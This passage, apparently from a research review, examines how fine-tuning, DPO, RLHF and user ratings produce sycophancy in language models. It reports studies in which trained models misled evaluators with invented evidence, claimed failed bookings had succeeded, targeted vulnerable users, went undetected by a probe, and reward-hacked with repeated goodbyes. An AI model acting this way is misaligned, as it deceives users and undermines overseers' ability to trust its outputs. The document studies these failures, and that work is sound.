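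These results count against the idea that preference training creates most of the sycophancy in these models, but it may still create some. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct multiple-choice answers when challenged 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Yang and colleagues found only a small increase, probably in part because the tests differed. Their simulated user escalated through four kinds of rebuttal, and the fine-tuned model already gave in about 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues averaged over eleven single challenges, on questions that every model in the study had answered correctly.

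The DPO data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. In about half the data, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every preferred answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

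This is strong evidence that preference training can move sycophancy in either direction, since the prompts and answers were the same in both runs. The result also fits the formula for the optimal policy, because DPO's implicit reward here rises for whatever the preferred model does more often than the rejected one. If the reversal had only changed the sign of a constant reward gap, the rate would have fallen to about 3%, so the simple version of the formula correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

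Yang and colleagues offer further evidence for the role of fine-tuning. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to siding with the user, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. Average activation was similar for fine-tuning and preference data in two of the three model families, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning. That comparison probably understates the effect of preference training, in which the model learns from the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the preferred answers alone, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO.

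#### Following a hint and giving in to a challenge

Studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and treated two behaviours separately. In one test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and how much the claim reduced it. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead.

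Every base model moved towards the suggested answer. The sources and wordings that moved base models more also tended to move their released descendants more, with the direction matching in 196 of 200 comparisons. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation, so much of the movement may not be deference. Later training made the lead of a model's original answer two to twenty times as large, so the released models changed their answers less often, although in most families the claims moved them at least as much as they moved the base models.

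In the other test, the user replied to a correct answer by saying that it didn't seem right and asking whether the model was sure. The base models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

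Certainty offered less protection when the user named a wrong alternative. In that case, OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers. This makes the factor p(1 − p) in the amplification formula less reassuring, because p is the rate of agreement on the whole prompt, including the user's objection. A model can answer a direct question with certainty and still have a high p once someone objects.

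Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, place the origin later. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and wrong worked examples. In four of five model families, the base model changed its answer to match the cue less than 4% as often as the assistant version did. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose developers had used earlier assistant models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. These results are hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models followed suggestions in the prompt more often than the models trained from them. The two studies used different prompts, and Gupta and colleagues pooled results for sycophancy with those for other cues.

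#### Averages and individual questions

Even "pretraining" may be too coarse a category. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. They gave each model a short moral story, supplied a verdict as if the model had already given it, and then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the reversal rate was at first 24 percentage points higher after disagreement than after a neutral remark. This gap grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps once developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the gap grew mainly during fine-tuning, from 10 to 27 points. These timings suggest that conversational training data matters, whichever stage it is used in.

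The average rate of giving in typically changed by 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others. Which questions a model gave in on changed much more. For stated opinions in six released models, using the pattern after DPO to predict the final pattern removed 85–98% of the remaining error, while using the base model's pattern removed at most 15%. A small change in the average can therefore hide large changes on individual questions. The amplification formulas allow for this because the reward gap is positive on some prompts and negative on others, but Huang and Cai did not measure reward gaps.

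#### What the open models can't settle

These findings are consistent with the formulas, in which preference training can increase or reduce agreement only if the model already shows some. The dispute is about how much each training stage contributes to an assistant's sycophancy. In the small open models that researchers have examined, much of the sycophancy was present by the end of fine-tuning, so correcting only the preference data would leave a good deal of it in place.

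However, these models are a poor test of whether human approval causes sycophancy. AI judges selected the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and about half of those for OLMo 3, and in most of OLMo 3's other pairs the preferred answer was simply the larger model's.

Human approval may also have influenced the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues point out that leading AI models wrote a sizeable share of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. A small model could learn from their answers to agree with users, and its sycophancy would then appear at the fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the leading models' developers have not published their detailed training recipes.

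## Experiments that measure approval and correctness together

A developer who sees approval rise after RLHF can't tell from that figure whether the answers have improved. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that people approve, and f the share of wrong answers that people approve, known as the false-positive rate. Then

approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 55%. Training could raise it to 61% by making 70% of the answers correct, or by correcting nothing and making the wrong answers convincing enough that people approve 52% of them.

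To separate these cases, an experimenter must have people judge answers from before and after optimisation, without telling them which are which, and check the same answers against a ground truth. Questions such as whether a woman should open a bakery have no answer key, so researchers have used reading comprehension, programming and tasks set in invented shops. Experimenters can score correctness on these tasks, but correctness is only part of outcome quality.

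### Reading comprehension and code

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on two tasks. For question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and groups of three to five people had established the correct answers by reading them without a time limit. For programming, the model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

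The researchers used Llama 2 for questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programs, each with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both models on good examples and then optimised them with PPO. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest unit tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

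Thirty-five people then judged the question-answering model. They had three minutes per item and could read the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
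|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the increase.

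An evaluator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so after training with the task-specific reward the evaluators did worse than a coin. If about half of the answers were correct throughout, a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would have added 12 points to overall approval. The actual rise was 6 points, which suggests that people also approved fewer of the correct answers. (This is a rough inference, since the two figures come from different subsets of questions.)

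Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the rise in error rates. The rates rose for more than 70% of the question-answering evaluators and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. Effort didn't appear to fall either, since the question-answering evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who were careless or blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than the average rater.

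The evaluators' written reasons suggest what changed. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first. They also passed the few tests that evaluators had time to write. On one problem, the program written after RLHF passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but only the later program passed every test the evaluator tried.

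As a control, the researchers repeated the training with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less. The larger increase in false positives therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

These models were harder to catch with one existing method because nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. This type of probe works almost perfectly on a model that developers have deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on programs written by the RLHF-trained models.

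### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on the question-answering result. They examined the training code and found that the reward models had scored arguments without access to the passage, and that the policy had received only the passage's first few hundred tokens. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, the answer was no in 86–88% of cases.

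A policy in this position can hardly learn to answer better, and a reward model without the passage can't penalise an invented quotation. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. As in the original experiment, the learned reward rose while accuracy slipped.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They tested this setup only with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human evaluation.

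Chandna and colleagues regard the missing text as two major bugs that any developer would want to fix. They report that Wen and colleagues consider the reward model's limited information a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Simulating that limit is reasonable, but the original paper describes the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention that the reward model lacked the passage. Its figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

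The critique by Chandna and colleagues goes too far in attributing the combination of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the model or the prompts must have mattered as well. A policy whose accuracy stays flat may still be learning to write more persuasive arguments, and only a human evaluation could show whether it is.

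The human measurements still hold, because the evaluators had the passage. They approved more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained. The programming result also looks more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. The training code cut off roughly a third of them and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment with the limits removed.

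Together, the original runs and the corrected one fit Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observability. RLHF improved accuracy when the reward model could compare an argument with the passage, but not when it had only the argument. A developer can supply a missing passage, but nobody can supply the state of the man's bedroom wall next spring, so in this respect rating advice about the future is more like the flawed experiment than the corrected one.

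### Time limits, small models and the stand-in reward

The three-minute time limit surely contributed to the evaluators' errors, since reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of items, whereas untimed readers had been reliable enough to supply the ground truth. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase in errors on its own. A longer limit might have made the increase smaller, but Wen and colleagues did not vary it, which they list as a limitation of their study. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers apparently spent less than three minutes, so the limit was not especially short for raters.

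The effect of model size is harder to guess. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so people have fewer wrong answers to approve, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The corrected run used a newer model of similar size, so it gives little evidence about scale. RLHF did make InstructGPT, a much larger model, more truthful, but this was measured on questions whose answers were already known.

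The programming experiment used an automatic check with very poor coverage as its reward. No one fitted a reward model to human choices, so the experiment was not RLHF in the strict sense. The check imitated a hurried evaluator rather well. Its results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while those verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 and with true correctness at only 0.49. A policy can probably learn to satisfy two fixed tests more easily than a varied group of people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other rewards. Still, the wrong programs also passed more often on tests the evaluators wrote themselves, which had played no part in training.

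### When the model has the fact

In the question-answering experiment, the policy usually lacked the information it needed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that sometimes had a relevant fact the customer lacked. In an invented online shop, a customer wants a feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices of three products. The researchers varied the assistant's data sheet for the cheapest product, which listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank.

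They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. (The models came from the team's earlier work on hindsight feedback.) For Llama 3 8B, these were the shares of answers claiming that the product had the feature:

| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
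| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The test used the three conditions equally often. When the assistant said that the product had the feature, it was right 73% of the time before RLHF but only 39% of the time afterwards, barely better than the 33% a customer would have got by assuming that the cheapest product always had it. Meanwhile, satisfaction rose sharply, and more than 80% of the answers after RLHF received the top rating.

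One possible explanation is that training had damaged the model's grasp of the facts. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability p that it gave to each statement being true. They compared this with y, which is 1 if the model asserted the statement to the customer and 0 if it denied it. Their measure is

index = 1 − |correlation of p and y|.

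An index of 0 means that the model's claims exactly follow its own probabilities, or exactly reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the claims are unrelated to the probabilities, which corresponds to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, or speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model could still report much of the data sheet when asked directly, but this knowledge had less influence on what it told customers, so more knowledge would not have solved the problem.

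The researchers also studied paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. They estimated how much worse customers' purchases turned out when an answer contained paltering. The estimated loss in utility associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

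The shop is an extreme case, because a false yes pleases the customer immediately and he cannot check it. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured became only 8–10% more frequent after RLHF. A language model labelled the language in these scenarios. People barely agreed with one another about what belonged in each category, although the model matched the majority's label in 70–90% of cases.

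The study also includes larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers varied only the prompts for those, so the results don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Asking the models to reason before answering increased paltering and empty rhetoric, and giving the assistant an institution's interests to serve as well as the user's increased all four types. Liang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both made their before-and-after comparisons on models released in 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters. The effect could be smaller or larger in current assistants.

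### Agreeing with people and persuading them

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had not told the model their opinions, so it could not win approval by agreeing with them. Its wrong answers won approval by persuading the evaluators that they were correct.

Suppose the man with the damp wall says that the leak has stopped, and the assistant adapts its answer to his belief and recommends a paint. Now suppose he doesn't know whether the leak has stopped, and the assistant convinces him that it has by saying that a stain of that shape is always an old one. He may give a thumbs-up in both cases, even if the wall is equally wet.

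An experimenter can change only the user's stated view and see how the model responds. A model that merely agrees with users will reverse its answer, while one that merely persuades them will keep its answer and argue for it. The usual tests of sycophancy measure the reversal, so a model could score well on them and still be very good at defending its own mistakes.

The shop assistant case falls in between. The customer has not claimed that the product has an 8K screen, but he clearly hopes it does. A false yes is what he wants to hear, so it is sycophantic under the definition used here, and it also gives him a new false belief. The two routes can reinforce each other, since the affirming replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made people surer of their own view.

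If g in the covariance formula marks wrong but convincing answers instead of sycophantic ones, the same formula also gives the conditions under which optimisation makes those answers more common. The remedies may differ, however. Having strangers rate the answers might weaken agreement-seeking, if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, but it did not prevent persuasion in Wen and colleagues' study. None of their evaluators had any connection to the questions, and they still approved more wrong answers.

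### Training on simulated users

A user who presses a thumbs-up button has often just told the model about his own life, whereas a contractor usually judges a conversation that contains no information about himself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play such users and studied what training on their ratings might do.

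The experiments started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had already undergone safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all of the scenarios. Over several rounds, the model talked with simulated users, received ratings from them and was trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, risky personal decisions and politics. Harmful answers could earn high ratings. For example, some users rated an answer highly if it supported a wish they would have done better to resist.

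Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the emotional-support and political conversations, the policy learned to endorse what users wanted or believed, including harmful wishes and extreme views. In the booking conversations, users could not see that the booking system had failed, and the policy often told them that it had worked. In the conversations about risky decisions, the policy left out the drawbacks, and more of the simulated users went ahead. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

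Not all real users give exploitable ratings, so the researchers divided the users in the emotional-support conversations into two groups. The vulnerable users had profiles suggesting that they were easily influenced or overdependent, and they rewarded harmful validation. The rest had profiles suggesting independence, and they rewarded sensible answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained policy gave them harmful answers while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

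The policy can learn to give harmful answers to the vulnerable 2% of users even if the other 98% would rate those answers poorly, because it can answer each prompt differently and the vulnerable users' prompts contained clues to who they were. Which answers earn the most reward on those prompts depends only on those users' ratings. If the policy had to treat everybody alike, a harmful answer that earned +1 from vulnerable users and −1 from the rest would have an average reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training would suppress it. A smaller minority would provide less data to learn from, but would not change which answers earn the most reward.

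Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity can fail to detect such behaviour. Even when all users gave exploitable ratings, scores on these tests often hardly changed. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

The experiments tested two kinds of safeguard, with mixed results. Mixing conventional safety data into every round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in emotional-support conversations, even when this data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those would have been falsely reassured.

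Filtering worked better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was consistently the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the policy then began to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the emotional-support and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

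Letting the model reason before it answered didn't help much either. Its reasoning almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user.

#### How much simulated users can show

A language model playing a vulnerable user gives exploitable ratings because of how the researchers wrote its instructions. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such ratings exist, but not how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that real users plausibly have the relevant weaknesses: they like validation, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything an assistant does. This reply is persuasive for the booking conversations, where a real user would know as little as the simulated one. It is less persuasive for the risky decisions, where the simulation made harmful choices turn out pleasantly and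 so earn good ratings later in the conversation, a set-up the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

The simulated users also fall into two distinct types, and each type rates predictably. The model could target gullible users even when their profiles didn't state outright that they were gullible, but real users would give subtler clues and less consistent ratings. The model would probably need much more data to learn to target a real minority, although a widely used assistant collects far more ratings than this experiment did.

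Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Instead, they cited Wen and colleagues' human evaluation to support their results. Critics, including Carroll, who also worked on the simulated-user study, have since weakened that support. The critics doubt that the evidence shows much about training on paid annotators' judgements, but they accept that training on users' ratings is dangerous. Chandna and colleagues write that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

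## User ratings in deployed assistants

Williams and colleagues simulated their users, but companies with deployed assistants have ratings from real users. OpenAI, Meta and researchers at Anthropic have each published accounts of their ratings, although OpenAI's describes an accident, not an experiment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

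OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the primary signal was.

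Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The formula for the optimal policy shows how changes that seem harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before RLHF and that the original mix of rewards gives a reward gap of −0.4. At β = 4, training cuts agreement to 8%. If each of three changes adds 0.2 to the gap, any one of them alone gives 16% agreement, still well below the initial 30%. With all three, the gap is +0.2 and agreement is 49%.

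OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and it now calls that the wrong decision.

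The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, evidence much like the new reward signal. Even so, user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem. Perhaps people enjoy one flattering answer but get tired of repeated flattery, or recognise it when they see other people's conversations.

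The two posts do not establish what caused the change. OpenAI normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, but it published no separate results for these, and tests that did not measure sycophancy could not have shown which one was responsible. OpenAI says user feedback probably amplified the shift. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. The posts also leave some doubt about how new the ratings were, since the first describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of shaping ChatGPT's behaviour and the second describes it as an additional reward in this update.

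The incident is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's checks, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model sycophantic.

### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of user ratings at Meta by changing only the weight given to those ratings. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, called a Love reaction. They do this for about one answer in a thousand, most often in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing.

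The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict the chance of a heart. Because it learned from single answers, rather than the usual pairs of answers to the same prompt, it could also learn which conversations attract hearts whatever the assistant writes. For example, a user who has just said thank you is more likely to leave a heart than a user who has asked about tax. On new conversations, the model ranked a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time, though some of that success may have come from the users' words.

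Han and colleagues tested the effect of learning from single answers by splitting up the pairs in one of Anthropic's datasets. Accuracy at identifying the better answer fell by only 3%. However, they kept one answer from each pair at random, so the prompt gave no clue to whether that answer was the preferred one. The test therefore left out a difficulty found in Meta's data, where the prompt often does give a clue.

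The reward model nonetheless closely predicted how users behaved as a group. The researchers took ten candidate models that Meta had not optimised for hearts, scored their answers to 10,000 fixed prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried the models. The correlation was 0.95. Ten models is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

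They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements, had the same weights in all three versions (0.7 and 0.3), and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | 100 | 110 | 128 |
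| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain is uncertain at the lower weight, where the confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, but much clearer at the higher weight.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, but the difference between two scores implies how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. With a drop of 0.25, they would prefer the answer from the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time, and with a drop of 0.07, about 52%.

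Training on hearts mostly changed the assistant's manner. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Training on hearts also made the assistant end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a chat they have enjoyed. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and it replies that it was nice to chat and wishes him a wonderful day. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits something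 that correlates with the reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

The researchers did not measure whether the assistant agreed more often with users' mistakes, so the experiment is not direct evidence about sycophancy. They found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. They warned that, used alone, it would give too much weight to a positive tone, and recommended combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

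### Why accurate predictions of approval are not enough

A correlation of 0.95 with hearts says very little about the correlation with outcomes. Let a be the correlation between a model's average score and its heart rate, and b the correlation between its heart rate and the outcome quality of its answers. The correlation between score and outcome quality must then lie in the range

a·b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

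With a = 0.95, the range depends almost entirely on b:

| Correlation of hearts with outcomes (b) | Possible correlation of scores with outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 to −0.20 |

Improving the reward model pushes a towards 1, which narrows the range around b but doesn't change b. Han and colleagues had no data on outcomes, so b is unknown. They claim to optimise only a practical proxy for users' true satisfaction.

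Among ordinary candidate models, b could well be positive, because a generally better model gives better advice and probably gets more hearts for it. But training directly on hearts can increase them by other means, such as a warm goodbye, and then the relation seen among the earlier models may no longer hold. An accurate test of the ten candidates can't rule this out, since Meta had optimised none of them for hearts.

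### Whether people come back

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Retention is one of the easier long-term signals to collect. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, and chose hearts as their target partly because hearts were linked to retention. When the share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant that first day.

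These associations are modest. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean 31.6%. A 10-point rise is also 100 times the heart rate of 0.1%. Assuming that the share means hearts per answer, the most heavily optimised version raised it by 0.028 points. Even if the association were entirely causal, that would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. It may not be causal, because people who like a product tend both to react to it and to return to it. Retention figures for the three versions would have been a better test, but the paper gives none.

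Retention is an imperfect proxy for outcomes. Two weeks is too short for the man with the damp wall to find out whether the paint has held. Users may also return because the model agrees with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to go back for advice to a model that had taken their side. A developer who replaced thumbs-ups with retention might therefore reduce the bias towards individual answers that please users but keep much of the bias towards agreement.

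Training on user retention would also be difficult. A user may read dozens of answers before deciding whether to stay, and that decision provides only one signal for all of them. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions to a particular answer.

### How users rated harmful conversations

Some conversations contain evidence of how things turned out for the user. For example, a user may come back to say that he regrets sending a message the assistant wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and compared it with users' ratings.

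They studied what they call disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really his own, or with actions that go against his values. Their main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those with no relevant content, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remainder from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

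| Scale | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically relies on the assistant to decide what is right |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of his life |

More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for everything except severe cases. The first filter also missed a little over 10% of the conversations it should have passed on. The rates are better read as orders of magnitude.

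Reality distortion potential was the most common kind of severe case, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates were higher when people asked about their own lives. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

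Of the three scales, reality distortion overlaps most with sycophancy. In these cases, the assistant most often validated what the user already believed, for instance by treating technical glitches as proof that someone was spying on the user. It rarely invented false information. The other two scales mainly concern people who hand over their judgement, which they can do without the assistant agreeing with anything.

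The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average on all three scales. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise just because people rate more generously when they discuss relationships.

#### When the harm was visible

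The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. Users still gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief, but far fewer to those in which they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

This is roughly what one would expect if people rate conversations by the consequences they can see. A user who sends an AI-written message to his former partner and gets a furious reply knows that the advice went badly. But if a conversation leaves him falsely believing that his colleagues are stalking him, he has no reason to mark it down, because he doesn't know he was misled.

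However, how the researchers identified harm may explain part of this, because they had to rely on what users wrote. They counted expressions of regret as signs of a harmful action, and people who express regret will tend to give low ratings. They counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, and these usually come from satisfied users. The comparison would be more convincing if someone had established the harm without looking at the user's reaction.

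In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of a regretted or inauthentic action. Both figures probably understate how often these harms occur, because most people don't return to an old chat to report what happened.

#### Who presses the button

Users choose whether to rate, which complicates every comparison of thumbs-up rates. Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied with technical help and 70% with relationship advice, and that 1% of the dissatisfied users in each group press thumbs-down. If 2% of the satisfied technical users press thumbs-up, every 1,000 technical users give 14 thumbs-ups and 3 thumbs-downs, so 82% of their ratings are positive. If gratitude makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up after relationship advice, there are 28 thumbs-ups for the same 3 thumbs-downs, and 90% of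 ratings are positive even though the two groups are equally satisfied.

The higher ratings for flagged conversations could therefore come partly from which users chose to rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also lacked ratings of alternative answers, so they can't say that the same users would have liked a more careful reply less. These limits weaken the claim that people prefer such conversations, but a reward model trained on the data would still learn from the thumbs-ups it received, including any excess caused by self-selection.

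The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. The rise continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Different kinds of people may also have started to use the assistant or to rate it. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

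#### A test of a preference model

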